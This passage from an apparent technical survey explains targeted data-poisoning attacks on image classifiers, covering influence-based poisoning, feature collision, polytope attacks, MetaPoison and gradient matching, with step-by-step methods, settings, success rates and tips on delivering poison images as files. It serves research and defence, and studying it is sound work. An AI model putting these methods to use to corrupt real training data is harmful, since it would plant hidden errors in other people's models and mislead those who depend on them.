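4. Raise each pixel value by a fixed step $\alpha$ where the slope is positive, and lower it by $\alpha$ where the slope is negative.
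5. Move any value that has left the allowed range back to the nearest allowed value.
6. Return to the first step.

In symbols, steps 4 and 5 replace the training image $x$ with $\Pi\big(x+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g)\big)$, where $\Pi$ projects the result back into the allowed range. Koh and Liang used $\alpha=0.02$ and ran 100 rounds for each target. They describe the method as the training-set version of attacks that others had used on test images.

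The attack uses only the sign of each slope, which the influence function can get right even when its estimate of the size of an effect is badly wrong. Retraining in every round also keeps the error of the straight-line approximation small. Koh and Liang counted a success only when the retrained model misclassified the target, so their success rates do not depend on the accuracy of the estimates.

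The attack uses the slope of the loss under the target's true label, so it pushes the prediction away from the right answer without choosing a particular wrong one. This makes no difference with two classes, because there is only one wrong answer to push it toward.

The step is also much larger than the range each pixel can move in. Pixel values in Koh and Liang's released code run from −1 to 1, so a step of 0.02 is 2.55 grey levels, while the projection keeps each pixel within half a grey level of its original value. A single step therefore moves a pixel from anywhere in its allowed range to one end, and each later round either leaves it there or moves it to the other end. In effect, the 100 rounds search over patterns in which each pixel is at the top or bottom of its allowed range.

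### Dogs against fish

Koh and Liang attacked Inception v3, a leading image classifier of the time, already trained on ImageNet. They froze every layer except the last and trained that one to tell dogs from fish, two classes chosen because they look so different. The training set had 900 ImageNet pictures of each. The unpoisoned model classified 591 of 600 test images correctly.

They then attacked each of the 591 separately, starting each time from a clean training set. Altering one of the 1,800 training images flipped the prediction for 335 of the 591, or 57%. Altering two flipped 77%, and altering ten, under 0.6% of the training set, flipped all but one. Each target had its own poisoned training set and retrained model, so no single poisoned dataset caused all 335 errors.

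In another experiment, Koh and Liang used 30 photographs of the first author's dog in various poses and places, and looked for a single change that would raise their average loss. They altered one training image that was labelled as a fish but showed both a dog and a fish. The retrained model classified 16 of the 30 photographs as fish.

Koh and Liang also released code that replicates the paper's experiments, according to the description reproduced in ecosyste.ms' *kundajelab/influence-release*. One of its notebooks, available as notebook.community's *fig5 attack multiple*, contains the results of the attack on the dog. The clean model classified all 30 photographs correctly, with an average loss of 0.035. After the attack, the average loss was 1.36. Some predictions flipped, and the model gave one photograph only a 2% probability of showing a dog, but it still gave another 98.5%. Judging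 by the file names, the attack used a smaller step of 0.005 and 2,000 rounds, so it took much more computation than the attacks on single targets.

The dog experiment shows that one poison image can affect predictions on many views of the same subject, which an attack on a real camera would require. But Koh and Liang optimised the poison against the same 30 photographs they tested it on, so the result does not show how often it would flip predictions on new photographs of the dog.

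### Why such small changes are enough

An Inception v3 input is 299 pixels wide and 299 high, with three colour values per pixel, which makes 268,203 values. If $g_j$ is the slope for value $j$ and no value may change by more than ε, the largest effect on the target's loss, to first order, is

$$\max_{|\Delta_j|\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_j g_j\Delta_j=\varepsilon\sum_j|g_j|$$

The attacker reaches this maximum by moving every value the full distance in the direction of its slope, so the attack needs only the signs of the slopes. Each change has a tiny effect, but the effects all add up. If the slopes are of similar size, moving 268,203 values by half a grey level has the same first-order effect as turning 526 values from black to white, about as many as in a patch 13 pixels square. Random noise of half a grey level would typically have an effect about 518 times smaller (the square root of the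 number of values), because its ups and downs mostly cancel.

The frozen layers then amplify the change. Koh and Liang measured how far the altered images had moved and compared this with the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class. The movement was less than 1% of that distance in pixels but about equal to it in the final layer of features. For the picture altered to flip the prediction for the dog image, notebook.community shows a move of 11.1 in feature space, while the average fish picture lies 12.9 from the centre of its class. The last layer receives only the features, so its input has changed substantially.

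The effect on the target can be written out, because a single layer trained on fixed features is a logistic regression. Let $f(x)$ be the feature vector of an image. Suppose that the target $x_t$ shows a dog and that the training image $x$ has the label "fish", to which the model gives probability $q(x)$. The influence formula then implies that the training image pulls the target's score towards "fish" by

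$$\frac{1-q(x)}{N}\;f(x)^\top H^{-1}f(x_t)$$

The effect of the attack is this pull after the alteration minus the pull before it. The attacker can increase the pull by making the training picture look less like a fish to the model, which raises $1-q$, or by giving the picture features that it shares with the target. In both cases retraining has to adjust the weights to fit a dog-like picture labelled as a fish, which also shifts the target's prediction towards "fish".

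This expression explains which pictures are best to alter. Koh and Liang found that ambiguous or mislabelled images work well, because the model has a high loss on them. The clean model was least confident about the picture of the dog and the fish, at 77%, and the next lowest confidence was 90%. The factor $1-q$ is therefore 0.23 for the first picture and 0.10 for the second, but only 0.001 for a picture that the model classifies with 99.9% confidence. The slope with respect to the pixels contains the same factor, so the attacker can achieve little by altering an image that the model already fits almost perfectly.

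The other important factor is $H^{-1}$. Koh and Liang observed that the attack tends to move a training image in a direction in which the training data vary little. The model then overfits in that direction and misclassifies the target. The feature space has 2,048 dimensions and there are only 1,800 training images, so there are at least 248 directions in which no training image has any component. Only a penalty on large weights constrains the weights along these directions.

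In the released code this penalty adds a curvature of only 0.001, so $H^{-1}$ multiplies a gradient in one of the empty directions by 1,000. Dividing by $N=1{,}800$ leaves a net factor of about 0.56. Suppose the altered picture and the target both come to have a component of length 3 in one such direction, which is modest next to a total move of 11.1. With $1-q=0.23$, the target's score moves by about $0.23\times 9\times 1{,}000/1{,}800\approx 1.15$. A score of 1.1 corresponds to a confidence of 75%, so this shift alone would flip a target classified with that confidence.

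### Saving the altered picture as a file

An ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which takes 8 bits. Koh and Liang required every altered image to have the same 8-bit representation as the original, so the two would look identical on an ordinary 8-bit display.

The same requirement makes the poison hard to deliver. If the altered image rounds to the same whole numbers as the original, saving it as an ordinary file erases the alteration. Someone who posts pictures on a website, or buys a lapsed domain to serve them, can deliver only files. To use the attack as the paper defines it, the attacker would have to change the fractional values after the victim's software loads the picture, or get the victim to accept a format with finer gradations.

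Shafahi and colleagues later described the bound as 2 grey levels, which would survive saving. But the notebook on notebook.community supports the paper's own account, since the largest change it records is 0.500 grey levels. The notebook also gives this change as 0.0039 on its scale from −1 to 1, which is easy to misread because the same number would mean a full grey level on the more common scale from 0 to 1. Koh and Liang may have used looser bounds in earlier versions. In an older working notebook, notebook.community's *ICML poisoned dogfish Copy2*, one set of poison images has a largest change of 2.0 grey levels, next to a comment that no pixel should change by more than 1.

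A change of exactly half a grey level is a complication because it puts a pixel value midway between two whole numbers. Most of the picture is at or near this midpoint, since the total change in the notebook is 1.88 by straight-line distance, and moving every value by the full half level would give 2.03. If the attack raises one pixel value of 120 to 120.5 and lowers another to 119.5, a program that rounds halves upwards would save them as 121 and 120, and one that drops the fraction would save them as 120 and 119. Both keep the difference of one level, although rounding upwards also brightens the picture by half a level. The pattern might therefore survive in the file as changes of one grey level, which are still too small to see.

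With ordinary rounding, however, any value that stops just short of the border rounds back to 120, so whether the saved image still works as poison depends on the software and on tiny errors in its arithmetic. Koh and Liang's notebook retrains the model on the unrounded values, so it doesn't show whether the saved image would work. An attacker who wanted to be sure could allow changes of a full grey level and search only among whole numbers, but the success rates would have to be measured again.

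The size of the bound also affects comparisons between attacks. Shafahi and colleagues compared the 57% with their own success rate of 100% on the same task with one added image. They reached 100% both with a penalty on visible change and with a firm bound of 2, but that bound is four times as wide as the one in the 2017 code.

### What the attack relies on

Koh and Liang changed the predictions of a deep network but retrained only its top layer, which, as they point out, amounts to logistic regression on fixed features. With a penalty on large weights, this problem has a single minimum and positive curvature in every direction, so the assumptions behind the influence formula hold. The deep layers only turn small pixel changes into large feature changes. The experiment is therefore good evidence for cases where developers reuse a published feature extractor, but it does not test influence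 functions on a network whose deeper layers also learn.

A single minimum also lets the attacker test the attack in advance. The attacker in this experiment has the network, the whole training set, the training method and the target image, and retrains a copy of the victim's model after every step. If the poison works on the copy, it should work on the victim's model too, because the victim's training leads to almost exactly the same weights. The notebook on notebook.community retrains the poisoned model three times, once from the altered picture itself, and the average loss on the dog photographs is 1.36 each time. An attacker who knew only part of the training set would have to try the attack on a substitute, and Koh and Liang did not test how well the poison would transfer.

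The attacker may also edit any picture already in the dataset, including the most ambiguous one. An outsider who contributes a few pictures doesn't have that choice, though they could contribute ambiguous pictures of their own.

The small training set helps the attack because each picture has a weight of only 1/1,800 and the data leave many directions of feature space empty. Shafahi and colleagues stress the second reason in explaining their own results on this task. With 2,048 weights and 1,801 training images, the model can fit every image, provided that no two are identical, so it is certain to overfit. They warn that a 100% success rate is not generally possible when retraining only the top layer. Koh and Liang likewise expected attacks to become harder as the number of training examples grows.

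However, the attack can work even if the model does not fit the poison image perfectly. In Koh and Liang's released attack, the penalty on large weights prevents a perfect fit. After retraining, the model gives the altered image only a 33% probability of being a fish, its training label, but the image still shifts the weights enough to flip the model's predictions for 16 photographs of the dog.

The clean model classified all 1,800 training images correctly, while the poisoned model misclassified only the poisoned image. A developer who listed the training errors would therefore find it, but might still dismiss it, since misclassifying a picture of a dog with a fish is an understandable mistake.

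Koh and Liang suggested looking for such attacks in feature space, where the altered picture moves a long way. But a defender normally has no original to compare it with and can see only its final position. That position is 14.0 from the centre of the fish class, compared with 13.0 before the attack and an average of 12.9 for fish pictures. A filter that removed the pictures farthest from the centre of their class might well keep the altered one.

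The paper does not report how much the single-target attacks damaged other predictions, but the older notebook on notebook.community gives one indication. In a draft attack on a picture of a fish, the model's prediction changed from "fish" with 99.7% confidence to "dog" with 93% confidence. The number of correct test predictions fell from 592 to 587 out of 600, a net loss of four besides the target.

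## 2018 to 2021: feature collision, gradient matching and networks trained from scratch

Koh and Liang's attack required an inverse Hessian, the victim's whole training set and retraining after every step. A year later, Shafahi and colleagues introduced feature collision, which requires only the target image and the victim's feature extractor. It works extremely well if the network's lower layers stay frozen, but poorly when those layers are also trained. By 2020, researchers had developed attacks that work on networks trained from scratch. The most effective of these, gradient matching, is closely related to influence functions.

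### Feature collision

The attacker picks a base image $x_b$ from the class whose label they want the target to receive. They then look for an image that resembles the base in its pixels and the target in its features:

$$x_p=\arg\min_x\ \|f(x)-f(x_t)\|^2+\beta\,\|x-x_b\|^2$$

Here $f$ is the feature extractor, and $\beta$ sets the penalty on visible change. If the target image shows a fish and the base image shows a dog, the poison image $x_p$ looks like a dog, so a reviewer labels it "dog", but its features are close to those of the fish.

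The attack alternates two steps. The first changes the pixels slightly to bring the image's features closer to the target's. The second takes a weighted average of the result and the base image, which undoes part of the visible change. Shafahi and colleagues ran at most 1,000 rounds and stopped early if the two feature vectors came within 3 units of each other, the smallest distance between any two training images.

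It is easy to see why closeness is enough. The last layer computes a score $s(x)=w^\top f(x)+c$ and classifies an image as a dog if the score is positive. Training on the poison image makes its score positive, and the target's score can't be much lower:

$$s(x_t)\ \ge\ s(x_p)-\|w\|\,\|f(x_t)-f(x_p)\|$$

The classifier therefore also labels the target a dog if the target is closer to the poison image in feature space than the poison image is to the decision boundary, a distance of $s(x_p)/\|w\|$. Before training, the poison image lies among the fish images. Training has to turn the boundary to give the poison image the label "dog", and the target ends up on the same side. In the experiments the boundary turned by 23 degrees on average, mostly during the first epoch, or pass through the training set.

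Shafahi and colleagues tested this on the dog-and-fish task of 2017, again retraining only the top layer of Inception v3. With one added image per target, all 1,099 attempts succeeded, with a median confidence of 99.6% in the wrong label. The clean model had an accuracy of 99.5%, so it must already have misclassified about five of these targets. When they added cats as a third class, the attack succeeded on all 100 targets.

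Koh and Liang had flipped 57% of their targets by editing one image already in the training set, whereas Shafahi and colleagues added a new one. In the influence formula, an added image contributes its whole gradient, while an edited image contributes only the difference between its new and old gradients.

The victim models also differed. Koh and Liang penalized large weights, which kept their model from fitting the poison image, whereas Shafahi and colleagues trained theirs until the loss was nearly zero and it classified every training image correctly, including the poison. The limits on pixel changes also differed. Given these differences, the gap between 57% and 100% doesn't show that feature collision is the better method.

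### When every layer trains

Shafahi and colleagues next attacked a small network in which all layers were trained. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training. The network had already learned these classes before it was trained for ten more epochs on the data with the poison added, so the experiment tested fine-tuning rather than training from scratch.

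A single poison image, a picture of a frog whose features matched those of a target aeroplane, failed to flip the prediction for the aeroplane. After fine-tuning, the poison image was back among the frogs in feature space, the aeroplane was still among the aeroplanes, and the decision boundary had hardly moved.

Feature collision depends on a flaw in the network's lower layers, which turn a tiny change in pixels into a large change in features. If those layers are frozen, training can fit the poison image's label only by moving the decision boundary. If they are trained too, they can correct the flaw instead, and every training step on a correctly labelled frog helps them do so.

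To work around this, Shafahi and colleagues blended a faint copy of the target into each base image, at 30% opacity, before optimising the features. Training could not easily remove this trace. They also used about 50 poison images, each made from a different base. To separate the target from the poison images, the network would have had to find features that distinguished it from 50 varied pictures, each containing a trace of it. Fine-tuning often moved the target into the base class along with the poison images instead. With 50 poison images, about 60% of attacks made the network classify a chosen bird as a dog.

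The attack failed if Shafahi and colleagues left out the overlay or the feature optimisation, or made all the poison images from one base. The overlay may also be visible. Where the base is black and the target white, a 30% blend changes a pixel by 76 grey levels, far outside the perturbation bounds used in other attacks. They still found the overlay hard to recognise in many of these small pictures, particularly for someone who did not know the target.

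### Surrounding the target

Feature collision also requires the victim's exact feature extractor, because two images whose features coincide in one network may lie far apart in another's feature space. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2019) relaxed this requirement. Its attack, Convex Polytope, alters several images of one class so that a weighted average of their features, with nonnegative weights that sum to one, equals the target's features. In feature space, the target then lies inside the shape whose corners are the poison images. A linear layer's score for a weighted average is the weighted average of its scores, so any linear last layer that puts every poison image in the class must put the target there too.

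The attacker surrounds the target with poison images in the feature spaces of up to 18 proxy models at once, hoping that they will also surround it in the victim's. No single poison image has to come close to the target, so the attack can tolerate larger differences between networks. With five altered ships among 500 training pictures and a frozen feature extractor, it succeeded close to 50% of the time or more on most of the victim networks, while feature collision never exceeded 50%. When all layers were trained, the attack almost never worked unless Zhu and colleagues surrounded the target in the features of several layers. It then succeeded in more than 60% of cases on networks of the same designs as the proxies, but rarely on GoogLeNet, whose design differed more.

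The optimisation can stop once the target is just inside the shape, where a small difference between networks can put it outside again. *Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) therefore gave all the poison images equal weight, which draws the target towards the centre and removes the slow search for weights. When all layers could change, this raised the average success rate by 26.75 percentage points and cut the computing time from 1,180 minutes to 98.

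They also attacked an object instead of a single picture, by centring the poison images on the average features of five photographs of a car from different angles. With a frozen feature extractor, the model gave the wrong label to 49.56% of photographs of the car from other angles.

The attacks in both papers can make fairly large changes, up to 0.1 per pixel, or 25.5 grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. When Aghakhani and colleagues reduced this limit to 0.01, the success rate with five poison images fell from 42.5% to 4.5%. Success also depends on the attacker's knowledge of the training data. When the proxies and the victim's feature extractor shared no training images, both polytope attacks succeeded only 20–25% of the time.

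### MetaPoison: looking two steps ahead

Feature collision needs a trained feature extractor, which a victim who trains from scratch doesn't have when training starts. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes poisoning methods like feature collision as heuristics for the underlying two-level problem. In *MetaPoison* (2020), Huang, Geiping and colleagues returned to that problem and approximated the victim's training with just two steps.

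Starting from parameters $\theta_0$, with learning rate $\eta$ and a training loss $R$ that depends on the poison images $X_p$, they compute

$$\theta_1=\theta_0-\eta\,\nabla_\theta R(\theta_0,X_p),\qquad \theta_2=\theta_1-\eta\,\nabla_\theta R(\theta_1,X_p)$$

They then use $\theta_2$ to compute the adversarial loss, which is the loss on the target image under the wrong label. Both steps are formulas that contain the poison pixels, so software can differentiate the loss with respect to every pixel. The attacker changes the pixels to lower the loss and repeats the process.

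Two steps are very few compared with the roughly 100,000 in a full training run, but Huang and colleagues argue that a longer calculation accumulates numerical error and fits the poison too closely to one run. Poison images made on one proxy worked only for that proxy at that moment in its training, so the researchers averaged over 24 proxies, each at a different stage. After every change to the pixels, each proxy trained for one more epoch on clean data, and any proxy that reached the last stage restarted from new random weights.

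Huang and colleagues' attack was the first clean-label attack to succeed on deep networks trained from scratch. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, they altered 1% of the training images and trained 60 victim networks for each pair of classes, six for each of ten target images. Success rates ranged from 40% to 90%, depending on the classes and the network. Feature collision had a 0% success rate at every poison budget they tried. Their attack could change each pixel by up to 8 grey levels and also shift the picture's colours slightly, so the total change to a pixel could exceed 8 levels.

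The poison images were not close to the target in feature space, even when the attack succeeded. Huang and colleagues could not explain simply how the images worked, and noted that defences based on detecting feature collisions might miss them.

The main drawback was the amount of computation. Making 500 poison images took about six GPU-hours with a small six-layer network and tiny pictures. Geiping and colleagues later put this at about 8,900 training epochs, because each look ahead runs through the whole dataset for all 24 proxies. They estimated that the same procedure would take more than 500 GPU-days on ImageNet.

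### Gradient matching

Geiping and colleagues used much less computation to imitate a mislabelled copy of the target. Such a copy affects training only through its gradient, so correctly labelled poison images whose gradient points in the same direction should have a similar effect.

Write $g_{\text{adv}}$ for the gradient of the adversarial loss and $g_p(\Delta)$ for the sum of the gradients of the $P$ poison images, each with its correct label:

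$$g_{\text{adv}}=\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_t,\theta),y_{\text{adv}}\big),\qquad g_p(\Delta)=\sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),y_i\big)$$

Matching the two exactly throughout training is not feasible, because the sizes of gradients vary enormously. A dog that the network already classifies well has a tiny gradient, whereas an otter labelled "dog" has a large one. Geiping and colleagues match only the direction, by minimising

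$$\mathcal{B}(\Delta)=1-\frac{g_{\text{adv}}^\top\, g_p(\Delta)}{\|g_{\text{adv}}\|\,\|g_p(\Delta)\|}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the gradients. $\mathcal{B}$ is 0 when the gradients point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite.

The attacker takes one network already trained on clean data and keeps its parameters fixed. They choose $P$ images from the class $y_{\text{adv}}$, add small random changes, and take 250 steps that lower $\mathcal{B}$. After each step, they cut any pixel change larger than ε back to ε. They repeat this from eight random starts and keep the set with the lowest $\mathcal{B}$. The calculation uses the parameters of every layer, whereas feature collision uses only the last layer of features. It uses only the target and the poison images, so the attacker needs no other training data once they have a trained network.

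The victim's random crops and flips, known as data augmentation, disrupt a pattern designed pixel by pixel. In tests on CIFAR-10 with ε = 16 and 1% of the images altered, the attack succeeded every time against victims that did not augment their data, but only 32.5% of the time against victims that did. Geiping and colleagues then applied random shifts, crops and flips to the poison images at every step of their optimisation and differentiated through them, so that the pattern had to work in many positions. This raised the success rate to 91.25%. Each of these figures comes from ten targets and eight victims per target. The standard error of the 32.5% is 12 percentage points, far smaller than the improvement.

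Other choices also affected the success rate. It was 40% with 50 optimisation steps instead of 250, and 61.25% with the squared distance between the gradients instead of the cosine.

### When ordinary training lowers the adversarial loss

Geiping and colleagues give a condition under which the victim's training also serves the attacker. Let $A(\theta)$ be the adversarial loss, $R(\theta)$ the loss on the whole poisoned training set, $\eta_k$ the size of the victim's step $k$ and $\gamma_k$ the angle between the gradients of $A$ and $R$ at that step. Suppose also that the gradient of $A$ changes by at most $C$ for each unit of movement in the parameters. The victim moves from $\theta_k$ to $\theta_k-\eta_k\nabla R(\theta_k)$, and a standard inequality for smooth functions gives

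$$A(\theta_{k+1})\le A(\theta_k)-\eta_k\,\|\nabla A(\theta_k)\|\,\|\nabla R(\theta_k)\|\cos\gamma_k+C\,\eta_k^2\,\|\nabla R(\theta_k)\|^2$$

The second term on the right is the reduction that the straight-line approximation predicts, and the third allows for curvature. The reduction is larger, and the adversarial loss therefore falls, if

$$\eta_k\,C<\cos\gamma_k\,\frac{\|\nabla A(\theta_k)\|}{\|\nabla R(\theta_k)\|}$$

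(The proposition in the paper's main text inverts this ratio, but the proof in the appendix gives it as written here.) Any angle below 90 degrees is enough if the step is small.

The second half of the proposition concerns the whole training run. If the cosine stays above some fixed positive number from a certain step onwards, and the victim's steps do not shrink too quickly, the gradient of the adversarial loss goes to zero. Without the second condition, training could stop anywhere. The gradient can go to zero while the loss is still high, so the proposition explains how the attack can work but does not guarantee that the prediction flips.

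The strongest assumption in gradient matching is that the training gradient stays aligned with the gradient of the attacker's objective at almost every step. The attacker aligns them at only one set of parameters, taken from a trained network, but the victim's network starts from random weights and passes through thousands of other sets during training. The attacker also aligns only the poison images' contribution to the training gradient, although at least 99% of the training images in these experiments are clean.

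The evidence that alignment carries over is empirical. Geiping and colleagues trained one network on clean data and one on poisoned data, and measured the cosine between the adversarial gradient and the gradient of each training batch. The average cosine was positive for both networks early in training. It then became negative for the clean network, so ordinary training was raising the adversarial loss, but stayed positive throughout for the poisoned network. If the changes were unbounded, the attacker could turn a poison image into the target itself, and the gradients would match exactly at any parameters, but a tight bound keeps the attacker well short of that case.

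### Results on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and Google's AutoML

To compare objectives, Geiping and colleagues kept their own procedure, including the augmentation, and replaced only the quantity it minimises. They ran MetaPoison separately with its original code. All victims trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images altered, and the success rates in 2020 were as follows:

| Victim network | Gradient matching | Bullseye Polytope | Feature collision | MetaPoison |
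|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, 6 layers (ε = 32) | 86.25% | 78.75% | 52.5% | 35% |
| ResNet-18, 18 layers (ε = 16) | 90% | 3.75% | 1.25% | 42.5% |

The two feature-based methods still worked on the shallow network but almost never on the deeper one. MetaPoison's figure for the small network comes from a run at ε = 16 because it did worse at 32, a bound its designers had not tuned it for. Aghakhani and colleagues cite a shared benchmark on larger images in which Bullseye Polytope beat gradient matching, so the ranking does not always hold.

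All the poison images come from one class. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size, so an attacker with a budget of 1% of the training set alters a tenth of the images in that class. When the same budget was spread over several targets at once, the success rate fell to 65% for two targets and 36.25% for four.

Gradient matching needs only one trained network, so the attacker can download a public one, and poisoning ImageNet took less than four GPU-hours. With 0.05% of the images altered by at most 8 grey levels, the attack succeeded on eight of ten targets (80%), each tested with one ResNet-18 trained from scratch. This was the first targeted attack of its kind to work on the full dataset, but a result from only ten trials is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 45% and 97%.

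The class matters even more here because ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so each makes up about 0.1% of the images, as Huang and colleagues pointed out when discussing poison budgets. An attacker who alters 0.05% of the dataset, all in one class, therefore alters about half of that class, and a budget of 0.1% covers nearly all of it. Half of the labradors in the dataset is only some 600 pictures, but an outsider with a few web pages would struggle to control that large a share.

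The attack can succeed even if the victim trains on only part of the poisoned data. When Geiping and colleagues removed a random half of the ImageNet training set, poisoned and clean images alike, the attack still succeeded in all five runs. With 70% removed, it succeeded in three of five.

Both groups also attacked Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trained a classifier on a customer's data without revealing the network or its training settings. Huang and colleagues uploaded poisoned copies of CIFAR-10, and over 15% of attacks succeeded with 0.5% of the images altered. Geiping and colleagues uploaded a poisoned ImageNet with a single target, 0.1% of the images altered and a looser bound of 32 grey levels. The wrong label was the model's top prediction in one of five training runs and among its top five in all of them. The attack can work on a system whose design the attacker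 doesn't know, but one ImageNet target is too few to estimate how often it would succeed.

### The influence function inside gradient matching

Geiping and colleagues derived their objective from the mislabelled copy. It also follows from the influence formula, with one large simplification. When the attacker changes $P$ training images, the formula predicts that the adversarial loss changes by

$$-\frac1N\,g_{\text{adv}}^\top H^{-1}\big(g_p(\Delta)-g_p(0)\big)$$

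where $g_p(0)$ is the sum of the gradients of the unaltered images. Now replace the Hessian $H$ by the identity matrix, which treats the training loss as equally curved in every direction. The prediction becomes

$$-\frac1N\Big(g_{\text{adv}}^\top g_p(\Delta)-g_{\text{adv}}^\top g_p(0)\Big)$$

The second product does not depend on the changes, so the attacker lowers the adversarial loss most by making the first product, $g_{\text{adv}}^\top g_p(\Delta)$, as large as possible. This product is the numerator in Geiping and colleagues' objective. Of the two lengths in the denominator, $\|g_{\text{adv}}\|$ is constant because the parameters are fixed, so gradient matching maximises the simplified influence divided by the length of the poison gradient.

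The two-point regression example shows what that division removes. At the fitted parameter, 0.0263, the target's gradient under the wrong label is 1.026. Moving the second training input from 0.95 to 1.01 raises that example's gradient from 0.974 to 1.037, so the product of the two gradients rises from 0.999 to 1.064. The product correctly indicates which way to move the input to flip the prediction. With a single parameter, two positive gradients always point the same way, so the cosine stays at 1 and gives the attacker no guidance. A network with millions of parameters has far more directions to match. Consistent with this, Geiping and colleagues found that the squared distance, which takes length into account, worked better than the cosine on very narrow versions of ResNet-18 and worse on wider ones.

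Replacing the Hessian by the identity also has a meaning of its own. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, arrived at the same product by asking what a single training step does. A step on example $z$ changes the parameters by $-\eta\,\nabla\ell(z,\theta)$, so the loss on a test example $z_t$ falls by approximately

$$\eta\,\nabla\ell(z_t,\theta)^\top\nabla\ell(z,\theta)$$

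Their measure, TracIn, adds up this quantity over all the steps that used $z$. In practice, they use only a few checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training. TracIn requires no Hessian and does not assume that training has reached a minimum. On a small network for handwritten digits, the predicted and actual changes in loss at each step had a correlation of 0.978. An attacker designing a poison image needs to know what effect an example would have had if it had been in the training set, and Garima and colleagues note that TracIn can also estimate this.

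The inverse Hessian accounts for how the other training examples pull the parameters back after a poison image moves them. After a single step on the poison image, this has not yet happened, so the simple product is accurate. Over a full training run, the pull is strong in directions where the data vary a lot and weak where they vary little. Koh and Liang's attack exploited the weak directions. Gradient matching counts all directions equally, so it cannot target the weak ones. It relies on many poison images that repeatedly push the parameters in the same direction throughout training.

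The same calculation has since become a common way to measure influence. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) describes a version called GradCos, which replaces the product with the cosine because some unusual examples have very large gradients and would otherwise be rated too influential. Researchers often compute the score at only the last checkpoint to save computation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, cautions that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimate less accurate. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) nevertheless uses the cosine at the last checkpoint to find which training examples lead a language model to give harmful answers. These methods use the cosine to rank fixed training data, whereas Geiping and colleagues change the data to raise the cosine.

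## 2017 to 2025: how far influence estimates can be trusted in deep networks

Gradient matching treats the training loss as equally curved in every direction, yet it flips predictions in networks trained from scratch, so an attack can succeed with a crude estimate of influence. Since 2017, researchers have disputed how accurate the full estimate, which includes the Hessian, is in deep networks. The usual test is leave-one-out retraining, which removes one training example, retrains the network, and compares the change in loss on a test example with the change the influence function predicted.

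### Checks against retraining

Koh and Liang first ran this test on logistic regression, which meets the assumptions of the derivation. They trained a model with 7,840 parameters to classify handwritten digits, using 55,000 images from the MNIST dataset. They then picked a test image that the model got wrong and removed, one at a time, the 500 training images with the largest predicted influence on it. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. Stochastic estimation was also accurate, even with only 50,000 samples, fewer than the number of training images.

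Koh and Liang then tried a small convolutional network, which slides learned filters across the image. It had 2,616 parameters, and they trained it on a tenth of the MNIST training set. After 500,000 steps it had still not converged, and its Hessian was not positive in every direction, so they added damping of 0.01. For the 100 most influential images, the predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.86, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship. They measured the actual changes by continuing training from the existing parameters for 30,000 steps. The changes are harder to predict when a victim trains from random weights.

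Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested whether this result holds for other networks. They began with a network that classifies irises from a few measurements and is small enough for its Hessian to be inverted exactly. The predicted ranking of training examples had a correlation of 0.97 with the ranking from retraining when they used weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.508 when they didn't. Widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers lowered it too. The largest curvature of the loss rose with depth, which makes a straight-line approximation less accurate. Stochastic estimation did only marginally worse than the exact inverse, so most of the error came from the influence formula itself.

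On larger networks, they took the test image with the highest loss and the 40 training images with the most influence on it. The correlations between predicted and actual changes were as follows:

| Network | MNIST, with weight decay | MNIST, without | CIFAR-10, with weight decay | CIFAR-10, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.95 | 0.41 | not tested | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
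| VGG13 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.32 |

ResNet-50, the deepest network, had low correlations throughout, but the other results were less regular than the paper's title suggests. On CIFAR-10, the estimates for two of the deeper networks were better without weight decay. The correlation also depended heavily on the choice of test image. For LeNet on MNIST, it was 0.83 for the test image with the highest loss but 0.28 for one with a typical loss. In the small network, the estimates were good for the most influential training images and much worse for images with low influence. An attacker can choose which images to alter, so the accuracy for the most influential images matters more to them.

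On ImageNet, Basu and colleagues found correlations below 0.15 for both test images they tried. However, the retraining results were themselves unreliable. When they trained the original model for two more epochs with no image removed, the loss on one of the test images fell by 0.679. The effect of removing one image out of 1.2 million can hardly stand out against changes of that size. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) later re-examined these experiments, along with the metrics and procedures that researchers use to validate influence functions.

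### What the estimates approximate

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argued that influence estimates for deep networks are accurate answers to a different question. They split the gap between an estimate and retraining into five parts:

- **Warm start.** The formula describes small movements away from the trained parameters. Retraining from random weights may end at a different minimum altogether.
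- **Proximity.** Damping, which makes the Hessian invertible, also penalises movement away from the trained parameters.
- **Non-convergence.** If training stopped early, retraining also moves the parameters simply because it trains for longer.
- **Linearisation.** The formula replaces a curve with a straight line.
- **Solver.** Conjugate gradients and stochastic estimation only approximate the product with the inverse Hessian.

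They measured each part by how far it moved the model's outputs on the training data. For logistic regression, all five parts were small. For neural networks, the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps accounted for most of the difference, while the linearisation and solver errors were usually at least ten times smaller.

Bae and colleagues therefore defined a quantity that leaves out the three large gaps, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Let $\theta^s$ be the parameters at which training stopped, whether or not they are a minimum. Give example $z$ an extra weight $u$, as before, and define the new parameters as

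$$\theta(u)=\arg\min_\theta\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N D_i\big(F(x_i,\theta),F(x_i,\theta^s)\big)+u\,\ell(z,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2$$

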